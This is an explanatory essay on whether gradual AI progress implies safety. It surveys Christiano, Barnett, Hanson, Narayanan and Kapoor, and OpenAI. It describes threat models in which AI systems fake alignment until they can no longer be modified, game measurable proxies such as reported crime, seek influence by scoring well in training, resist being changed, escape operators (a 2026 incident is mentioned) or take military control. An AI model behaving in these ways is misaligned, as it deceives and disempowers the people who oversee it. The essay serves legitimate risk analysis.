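# Continuous AI takeoff and catastrophic risk: why gradual progress does not imply safety

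## What continuous takeoff means, and the three claims it was taken to settle

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to far exceeding human abilities. Some researchers expect a discontinuous takeoff, in which one system or project breaks sharply from earlier trends. Gradualists think the more likely course is a continuous takeoff, in which progress roughly follows earlier trends and no project leaps far ahead of all earlier ones.

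The disagreement matters for AI safety because the best-known early accounts of an AI catastrophe involved a sudden jump, in which a single system improves itself, escapes human control within days or hours, and takes over. If such a jump is unlikely, so is that scenario, and some people concluded that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe at all. Several leading gradualists rejected this conclusion. The most prominent was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose 2018 essay on takeoff became a main reference point for the debate.

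### Three measures of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the clock. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he considered how long it would take to get from AI at roughly human level to AI that radically surpasses people. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the process with a simple ratio:

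rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply after the system reached human level, first because success would attract investment and then because the system would do most of the work of improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much. He therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

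The endpoints of this measure are vague. People who agree on every observable fact may still disagree about when AI reached "human level". *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) used economic growth instead. It defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. A takeoff that fails this test is fast.

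Output that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, so a doubling time of *n* years in the test corresponds to annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose annual output growth has long been 3%, then rises to 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 45, 70 and 100% in successive years. This takeoff is slow because output more than doubles over the four years from 15% to 30% growth, before the year of 100% growth. If growth instead goes from 3% to 30% for one year and then to 100%, the takeoff is fast despite the intermediate year, because output rises by only 42% in the four years before the year of 100% growth. But four years of 19% growth followed directly by a year of 100% growth would count as slow, so a slow takeoff can happen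 within five years.

*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines whether history contains anything faster than a slow takeoff in this sense, scaled to longer periods. It reports two apparent cases, both ancient. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled within four thousand. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though records for that period are sparse. There have been no exceptions in the roughly five thousand years since, which favours the gradualists. The older exception is less reassuring because it coincides with the beginning of agriculture, and a change in the basis of the whole economy is arguably the closest precedent for advanced AI.

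World output is also an indirect measure of what AI systems can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of the discontinuous view, expected output to grow at about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that regulation and slow adoption can keep a capable technology from raising growth. In his example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. If he is right, a takeoff could fail Christiano's test even though AI capability had risen smoothly in the laboratory.

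Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress, so that no single project jumps ahead with a system much more competent than any before it. This definition doesn't depend on elapsed time or economic growth. Barnett preferred "continuous" to "slow" because he thought elapsed time mattered less than whether one project could break the trend. His example was the generative adversarial network, a technique for generating images. In 2014 it produced poor black-and-white faces and by late 2018 nearly photorealistic ones, yet each paper made only minor improvements on the last and used more computing power.

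A takeoff could be slow by Christiano's test but moderate, or even fast, by Bostrom's clock. Bostrom's clock starts at human-level AI, whereas Christiano was mainly concerned with the years before that point. He thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of still better AI systems, was very likely. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (Martin, 2020) quotes his interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, in which he said people working on AI safety roughly agreed that progress would already have exploded by the time AI reached human level, and disagreed mainly about what would come before that.

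A gradualist doesn't have to be certain that takeoff will be gradual. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Larger effects, sooner

Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, and so arrives earlier. If the slightly worse version of a superintelligent AI is very powerful, it will have transformed the economy before the full version appears. He suggested that AI that was "merely very powerful" might bring economic growth of 50% a year before later systems brought 100%, and he thought the gap between the two was likely to be years rather than months or decades.

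In this sense, as Christiano put it, slow takeoff means that "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". He was comparing how the world would look as superintelligence approaches under each view, not describing a fast takeoff stretched out and delayed. On the fast view, the world at that point still looks much as it did in 2018, except that one developer is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. On his view, weaker AI has by then changed the world radically, and any safety plan has to work during that upheaval.

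In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner" because the two sides do not assume the same date for superintelligence. Gradualists usually expect large effects at a later date, even if they expect them earlier relative to superintelligence.

Martin notes that, if the two views agree on how difficult AI research is, the continuous path reaches human level earlier, because partly capable systems speed up the research along the way. But Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting, observes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that in practice people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect to wait longer for the first milestone. Christiano's claim that large effects come before superintelligence is therefore sound as a claim about order, but it does not settle calendar dates.

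It does, however, separate him from people who expect no takeoff. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical about extreme risks from AI think automating scientific research would speed up progress only modestly. On what she calls the "slow" view, the world becomes unrecognizable within years of science being automated, so it is a mistake to treat gradualists as sceptics of this kind.

### Intent alignment and the three claims

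The measures above concern what AI can do or its economic effects, but the risk also depends on what AI systems try to do. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano later called this property intent alignment, for example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast.

The definition covers motives but not knowledge or ability. Christiano gave the example of an assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because they were trying to do what H wanted. Teaching them more about H would make them a better assistant without making them more aligned. Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise, particularly because it is unclear how to apply words such as "motive"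 to an AI system. Even so, it makes clear that a system may become steadily more capable while its alignment improves, stays the same or gets worse.

With this in hand, it is possible to state separately three claims that people often merged:

- AI capability grows smoothly, and no project leaps far ahead of all those before it.
- Alignment is tractable: developers can achieve intent alignment with the time, methods and effort available to them.
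- Institutions respond well: when problems appear, developers, states and international bodies deal with them in time.

Continuous takeoff, as Barnett defined it, is only the claim about capability. The evidence for that claim comes from the history of technology and from how AI systems have improved. Evidence on alignment has to come from how training methods affect a system's motives, and evidence on institutions from how companies and governments behave under pressure.

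The claims can also fail separately. Capability might grow smoothly, with each system slightly stronger than the last, while developers never find a reliable way to make any of them try to do what people want. Or researchers might find a method that works, but a company in a hurry might not use it. Conversely, someone might expect a sudden jump and still be optimistic because they think alignment will be easy.

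Gradual progress can still help with safety because it gives researchers time to study weaker systems and gives governments something to react to. Barnett even suggested dealing with many alignment failures as they arise. But these opportunities help only to the extent that people use them, and the definition of continuous takeoff doesn't assume that they will.

### How the claims ran together

Martin wrote his post to separate two possibilities that people often confused, discontinuous progress and fast but continuous progress. He uses "discontinuity" for a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a sudden step in capability or in its rate of change, whereas a fast takeoff requires only a single steep curve.

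Hyperbolic growth shows the difference between speed and continuity. In its simplest form, the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A doubling in eight years is followed by doublings in four years, two years and one year, with no break in the curve. This path is slow by Christiano's test, but the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also treats speed and continuity as separate properties.

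Martin was also answering the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had argued that the newer, gradual accounts of AI risk shared little with the older ones except their conclusion. Martin thought this overstated the difference. In Martin's view, the older argument that AI able to improve itself will progress very quickly still held, although people had become less confident that the fast period would begin with a jump.

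The word "slow" caused a further misunderstanding. One reader who commented on Christiano's essay called the label misleading because it suggested human-level robots at work for decades or centuries, with plenty of time for society to adapt. Bostrom had meant something close to that by a slow takeoff, but Christiano was describing a few years. It might be reasonable to expect institutions to adapt over several decades, but that expectation does not carry over to so short a period.

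Another comment on the essay from 2018 explicitly describes the inference from gradual progress to competent institutions. The commenter reported that talk of slow takeoff normally came with a vague sense that there was no need to worry, because "our usual institutions will be able to handle it". This is one person's impression and does not show how common the view was. In a separate forum discussion, a participant said they knew of nobody who argued that a moderate takeoff would be fine by default. Another replied that they had heard many people imply this by dismissing superintelligence solely because they thought a sudden takeoff was unrealistic. People seem mostly to have assumed the inference without stating it, which may be why they seldom distinguished the three claims.

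More careful authors made weaker claims. In an essay published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a good outcome was more likely if takeoff was slow, partly because concern about safety would then spread through society and bring far more work on the problem. This compares slow takeoff with fast takeoff and does not imply that slow takeoff is safe. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also says that slow takeoff is safer overall, but that much of the benefit depends on institutions that can notice and prevent problems.

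Christiano had attached a similar condition in the original essay. He wrote that if takeoff is slow, it will become obvious well in advance that AI is going to transform the world, researchers will have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers will have time to understand what is happening and respond. But he expected all of this to happen within a few years, in a world changing very quickly, and warned that without preparation "we could easily drop the ball".

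## The case that gradual progress makes AI risk manageable

Barnett made one of the clearest arguments that gradual progress makes AI risk manageable. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* discusses an old worry, the treacherous turn. A weak AI system has a reason to pretend to share its developers' aims, since they could otherwise modify it, and it may turn on them once they no longer can. Barnett saw two ways to deal with this. Developers could use extreme caution and try to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could monitor systems in use and shut down any found pursuing goals the developers had not intended.

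If a newly deployed system might leap to exceptional competence, developers have to get its values right the first time, so extreme caution is the only option. Under a continuous takeoff, Barnett thought it more promising to deal with failures as they arise. Each system would be only slightly better than its predecessors, including any that people were using to monitor it. He expected a failure to be closer to a bad product launch than to sudden world domination. His example was Windows Vista, Microsoft's unpopular 2007 operating system.

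Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI capability grows continuously, so each system is only slightly stronger than the ones before it.
2. Failures therefore appear while they are still small enough to recover from.
3. People can fix the failures they see, and the fixes also work on the next, stronger systems.
4. Those with the power to apply the fixes do so in time.
5. So the risk of a catastrophe is low.

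The first premise, continuity, partly supports the claim that failures appear while small, because a system barely stronger than its monitors has less chance of deceiving them or doing lasting damage. But continuity limits only the gap between one system and the next, so the gap between the newest system and the people in charge can still become very large. If each generation is 20% more capable than the last on some scale, the newest system after ten generations is about six times as capable as the first, even though each system was only 20% more capable than the one monitoring it. By then people depend on a chain of AI monitors, each of which has to report honestly on its successor.

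Continuity has no bearing on whether people can fix the failures or will fix them in time. These premises need their own arguments, and small doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each of the three premises after continuity an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give all three together about 51%. The other 49% is the chance that at least one of the three is false, in which case the argument gives no reason to expect safety. It is not the probability of a catastrophe, since things might still go well for other reasons.

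Some critics of the sudden-takeoff story treated the speed of takeoff and the tractability of alignment as separate questions. A 2018 five-part critique of Bostrom argues in one part that a takeoff within days is implausible because experiments, prototypes and factories take time, however clever the designer. It discusses the tractability of alignment in a separate part, which would have been unnecessary if a slower takeoff were enough to make alignment tractable.

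### Why failures might appear early

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the continuous view to justify releasing its systems. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive at a single moment. Systems would then go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, the only way to practise for that moment would be to treat current systems with far more caution than their power seems to call for. OpenAI says this approach was behind its initial decision not to release GPT-2, an early text generator.

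By 2025 OpenAI saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and reasoned that people could learn from each system how to make the next one safe. In this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Under the resulting policy, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to its successor, while society has time to adapt.

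Barnett's argument needs people to notice small failures, since only then can the failures serve as warnings, and iterative deployment exposes many that laboratory tests miss. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give several examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The developers of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, evidently did not foresee the long conversations in which it behaved erratically. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in detecting the condition early. Deployment revealed the fault, but only after hospitals had begun relying on the tool.

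Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such cases that organisations will be slow to use AI where mistakes are costly. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them, and the spread of their use through society, which may require changes to laws, norms and the way firms work. In their view, each stage has its own speed limits, and most benefits and harms come from deployment. Electricity made little visible difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

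Narayanan and Kapoor's gradualism differs from Barnett's. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but expect the use of AI in consequential work to grow gradually, and they think their argument holds however fast the methods improve. Before an organisation lets a system make important decisions, they argue, the system has to prove reliable on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

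This argument gives a reason to expect failures to appear while they are small, and it would apply even after a jump in capability. It is weakest when a system behaves well because people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve detection too.

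Slow diffusion is also little protection against criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They think AI can favour defenders in cybersecurity, because defenders have better access to their own systems and can search them for weaknesses. But they expect schools, hospitals and power grids, which often have weak defences, to be at real risk during the transition.

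Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also said in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, that concrete signs of problems would appear before it was too late. OpenAI was more guarded. It warned against assuming "alignment by default" and called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for future ones. Barnett thought that if a continuous takeoff was likely, researchers should concentrate on the problems that nobody can solve as they come up. OpenAI's and Barnett's positions both allow for dangerous failures that have no small, recoverable version.

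### Control without alignment

Barnett says little about how people would fix the failures they found. Shutting down a faulty system removes the immediate danger but does not show developers how to build a better one. *AI as Normal Technology* offers a fuller answer by proposing to limit what AI systems can do rather than rely on their motives.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, its ability to change its environment. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that loss of control would also require a system to gain enough power to do catastrophic harm and then use that power against people. They think researchers who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about stopping systems from gaining power, and therefore focus on aligning systems that already have it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the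 effort into keeping AI systems from gaining power.

Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. Operators can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. They can give it access only to what its task requires (least privilege) and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

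If they are right, people could fix dangerous failures even if intent alignment turned out to be intractable. But the claim depends on their judgement that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not substantially outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is especially important because an AI system that could talk its overseers into anything could get round many of the controls. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique published about a year after the essay, disputes both predictions.

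Self-improving AI is another point of uncertainty. The guide argues that it would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove external obstacles such as regulation or the time that real-world experiments take. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They continued to defend the framework after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their operators' control in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presents their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

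OpenAI's answer relies more on alignment itself. The company looks for methods that work better as models become more capable, such as using AI to write critiques that help people find flaws in another model's answers. It believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligent systems but says this is "not yet proven". It also uses several safeguards so that a disaster would require all of them to fail. Three safeguards that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, but if the same deception defeats all three, the second and third give no extra protection against it.

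The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that is deeply pessimistic about alignment, criticised this plan in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The response objects that the plan for superintelligence rests on unproven assumptions and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them. OpenAI had admitted that the central assumption was unproven. The two sides disagree about whether a developer may test it by building more capable systems or must prove it first, and the smoothness of progress does not answer that question.

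### Who would act, and why

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) focuses on incentives and compares AI systems with organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than individual people and, in his view, smarter, yet they remain largely under control. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving every action or inspecting motives. An organisation's creators also have good reason to keep control of it, because if they fail they lose their investment and may face liability and retaliation. Hanson sees no reason why these mechanisms should stop working for AI.

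Hanson's exception was "foom", a sudden takeoff by one small team's AI system. Within hours to months, the system would outdo the rest of the world combined, either at stealing resources or at improving its own abilities. No court or competitor could then restrain it, so safety would depend on the initial design. Hanson considered foom unlikely. He saw only one other main reason for society as a whole to worry about AI risk at the time, which was a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one.

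In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson assumes that many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability, as with most technologies. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI system running a company or an army might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies. But Hanson compares this to a coup, a danger societies already know, and thinks the loss would fall mainly on whoever had lost control. For cars and aircraft, which can injure bystanders, he proposes liability insurance. He also expects people to have AI advisers and each powerful AI system to have AI rivals.

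The comparison works best when a failure is local. An insurer can pay for a crashed aircraft, and neighbouring states can contain a country whose army has seized power. Neither remedy would help much if many AI systems in many organisations failed together. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI systems would coordinate against the checks that competition imposes, but Hanson found this quite implausible. In 2019 Hanson also replied to Christiano's account of gradual loss of control with the example of ordinary organisations.

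Hanson also had an economic reason for waiting. Researchers will know more about AI systems once they can study them in detail, and money invested now will pay for more research later. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $11.5 million in 50 years but to less than $1.3 million in five. In his 2017 essay, Hanson had in mind innovations that might be decades or centuries away. A continuous takeoff can happen much sooner, in which case saving the money gains little.

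Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to regulation than Hanson does. Companies in industries such as mining, meatpacking and steamboats have often competed by cutting back on safety, because much of the harm fell on other people. In their account, these races ended when regulation made companies pay for that harm. They find the self-driving car industry encouraging. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

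They also describe a less successful case, social media recommendation systems. Critics have blamed these systems for many social harms, but it is hard to show what caused those harms, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This supports a more limited claim than the fourth premise requires, since institutions might respond well to a visible crash and poorly to damage that builds up across society. The essay also excludes military AI, although states at war may have strong reasons to keep using a risky system.

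Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, for failures that institutions do not prevent. This includes early warning systems, stronger cyber defences and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. With resilience, the argument does not require people to catch every failure, as long as they can survive the ones they miss. But resilience has to be built, and in their May 2026 essay Kapoor and Narayanan called the US government's record on it "underwhelming", which they attributed partly to its difficulty in passing laws and coordinating agencies.

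Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, went further, describing resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risk and writing that institutions need serious reform. Their work gives reasons to think that governments could respond well, but they also warn that governments are not yet doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier described "AI as normal technology" as a prescription as much as a prediction.

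OpenAI itself holds much of the responsibility for acting in time. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for handling severe risks, guides decisions about whether and how to release a system. In its 2025 post, OpenAI says it may restrict a dangerous system to trusted users or release only the tools developed with it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post subtly moved the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard would make it difficult to act while failures are still small, since early evidence is usually incomplete.

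OpenAI had been more explicit about the need for restraint in an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It considered a slower takeoff easier to make safe, but expected that AI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. In September 2026, an essay on OpenAI's website called for "extreme caution". Its author feared that no one was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, and thought interventions beyond the company's own were necessary.

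### What risks remain

None of these writers thought that gradual progress removed every serious danger. Barnett thought a country or company might still gain a large lead and use it against others. He gave the example of rifles, which improved only slightly each decade, but whose accumulated improvements helped the industrial nations of western Europe conquer much of the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI-assisted bioterrorism as a real risk but do not think it calls for defences specific to AI. They can also imagine an accident in which an AI agent that controls nearly every consumer device causes catastrophic loss of data. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and compare it to an asteroid that astronomers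 briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. Because they reject numerical estimates of AI risk as ungrounded, their essay does not conclude that the probability of a catastrophe is low.

OpenAI lists misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption as risks of AI, with outcomes that could include the irrecoverable loss of human thriving. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said it would operate as if the risks were existential. It argues for continuous deployment as a way to reduce a danger it takes seriously.

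Hanson granted that AI might displace workers, seize some resources from its owners or speed up cultural changes that leave the world worse off. He also observed that every generation gradually loses control of the world to the next, and that AI successors might continue the pattern. He thought preventing this would be very hard and "not obviously worth solving". Part of his disagreement with other researchers is therefore about values. Many researchers would call it a catastrophe if people slowly and peacefully lost control to AI systems that did not share their aims, but Hanson might see it as another change of generations.

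Robin Hanson came closest to inferring safety from gradual progress, though his conclusion was more about the value of early safety work than the probability of disaster. In 2022 he wrote that he was "honestly puzzled" by experts who rejected Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff but still treated AI risk as a priority. In the LessWrong discussion of *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a reader replied that Christiano, who still worried about AI coups, was one such expert. The reader wanted Hanson to say which of Christiano's premises was wrong. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2017 essay, had raised the same counterexample. It suggested that someone could accept Hanson's reasoning about when to spend resources and still think the warning signs had already appeared.

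## How control could be lost without a sudden jump: Christiano's 2019 account

Christiano set out his premises in March 2019 in *What failure looks like*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In his account, companies and governments adopt AI widely, and people lose control of the results without any one system leaping ahead of the rest. He thought failure would probably not match the stock image of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive strategic advantage.

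*What failure looks like* describes what would follow if researchers failed to solve intent alignment. In the comments on the essay, Christiano wrote that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay therefore does not show how likely a catastrophe is, but it does bear on whether one requires a sudden jump in capability.

### Goals that are easy to measure

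Machine learning works largely by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it needs a score soon after each attempt. In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to score whether her victory would bring about the society he wants. That requires understanding Bob's aims and how the election would affect them.

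Christiano gave other examples of measurable goals that serve as proxies for what people care about: reported life satisfaction for a good life, wealth on paper for effective control over resources, and reported crime for actual crime. Institutions already favour proxies, and Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

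An invented example shows how a proxy can improve when the goal it stands for does not. A police force faces 100 crimes, all of them reported, and has four units of budget. Each unit spent on prevention removes 5 crimes and their reports, while each unit spent on discouraging complaints removes 15 reports and no crimes.

| Units on prevention | Units on discouraging complaints | Reports | Crimes |
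|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 70 | 85 |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 95 |
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 100 |

Each unit moved from prevention to discouragement lowers reports by 10 and raises crime by 5. An AI system that minimises reports will spend the whole budget on discouragement, which cuts reports by 60 but leaves crime at 100. Spending the budget on prevention would cut reports by only 20, so anyone who sees only the reports will think discouragement is three times as successful.

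Suppose the city now sends auditors to look for suppressed complaints and adds the ones they find to the official count. If they find 70% of them, a unit of discouragement lowers the count by only 4.5, while a unit of prevention lowers it by 5, so the system switches to prevention and the patch works. If the system then gets better at hiding complaints and the auditors find only 60%, a unit of discouragement lowers the count by 6. The budget goes back to discouragement, and the official count falls from 80 to 76 while crime rises from 80 to 100. The system moves its whole budget only because the example ignores diminishing returns, but a real system would face the same incentive.

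Christiano expected this pattern in much of society. Companies would measure how well they served consumers by profit, and would eventually pursue profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors would try to use their profits to affect the world, and advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Legislation would seem to address real problems while weakening people's ability to perceive them.

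For a while people would notice such failures, improve the proxies and forbid particular abuses. As the economy became more complex, designing these fixes would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would have to leave that to trial and error too. The city in the example might replace its auditors with AI systems, but its measure of how well they audit would be another proxy. Eventually any large attempt at reform would meet opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

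Christiano thought people might never reach a consensus that a failure had occurred. They would be getting richer for a while. Many would sense that something was wrong, but their demands for reform would be poorly directed. A state that restrained its AI systems would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether the aims of the AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Barnett's plan of dealing with failures as they arise depends on people agreeing that something has failed, which they might not do in Christiano's scenario.

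Several readers thought people would cope better than Christiano described. One commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined a system that cuts reported crime by making the report forms longer. He thought people would quickly see what it was doing, and would have to patch it many times before it found a trick they missed. He expected public mistrust after major failures to slow adoption further, and the resulting systems to be about as well aligned as modern capitalism. But he was assuming learning systems only a little better than those of 2019, while Christiano was concerned with a later period, when people can no longer follow what the systems do.

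Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the industrial revolution, societies have used more and more proxies and optimised them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is evidence against the idea that heavier use of proxies does harm by itself. But throughout that period people did the reasoning that corrects the proxies, so it is weaker evidence about a world in which they no longer do.

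The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that AI might also improve human reasoning, so people could keep up. For this reason, he somewhat expected the proxy problem to be solved by default. He and Christiano disagreed about whether AI will improve people's judgement as fast as it improves the ability to exploit proxies. AI capabilities could grow smoothly in either case.

### Whether people could still change course

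A society that follows bad proxies might still recover. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) points out that AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in the proxy story. The story describes an existential catastrophe only if people end up permanently stuck in a worse world, and Christiano's essay was not very clear about why they couldn't get out. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could keep them there.

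The most familiar is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone loses. Clarke's example was predictive policing in the United States. He argued that police departments keep using biased algorithms because these are cheap and help them meet targets for reported crime. A chief who stopped using them would risk higher reported crime and damage to their own career. Shah doubted that this was a clear case, since people might on reflection prefer lower crime with algorithmic bias to higher crime with human bias.

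People who profit from the systems may also capture the regulators. Clarke noted that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules. A third obstacle is uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, because the standard measures keep improving. Society may also become so dependent on AI systems that it cannot function without them, and the systems may resist attempts to change them.

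Clarke found a precedent in the British colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori chiefs needed guns because their rivals were acquiring them, and trade with the British at first made the Māori better off. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict, and the Māori lost much of their control over their own future. A series of steps can therefore end in a loss of control even if each early one is beneficial and reasonable for the person taking it. The comparison is inexact because the British were a human society with aims of their own, while the systems in the proxy story need not start out with any wish to take over.

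Shah thought the main reasons to expect people to be unable to regain control were their dependence on AI systems and opposition from those systems. Christiano later took a similar view. In a remark that a reader quoted in the comments on *What failure looks like*, he described misaligned systems seeking power as the main way the proxy problem becomes permanent. The proxy problem alone therefore explains how people lose control better than it explains why they could never regain it.

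Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained that the essay's language led readers to imagine a peaceful decline into irrelevance, when the scenario ended with AI systems in control of military force. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technological progress accelerated explosively, and suggested that a takeover by force might follow within about a year of things going badly wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to prevent the outcome.

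### Systems that seek influence

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano considered systems that pursue goals other than their assigned task. He wrote that some patterns of behaviour, such as those of corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence and come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back.

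Training could produce an AI system of this kind without anyone intending it:

1. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that perform well.
2. Some capable policies may pursue goals of their own and understand that influence would help.
3. For such a policy, performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, since developers deploy the systems that perform well.
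4. It therefore scores as well as a policy that simply wants to do the task, and training has no reason to prefer the latter.

One reader found this circular, because training selects systems by their score and not by the influence they gain afterwards. Christiano replied with the example of a policy whose goal is to get paperclips in the very long run. It reasons that a good training score will help it get paperclips, so it scores well, and training keeps it.

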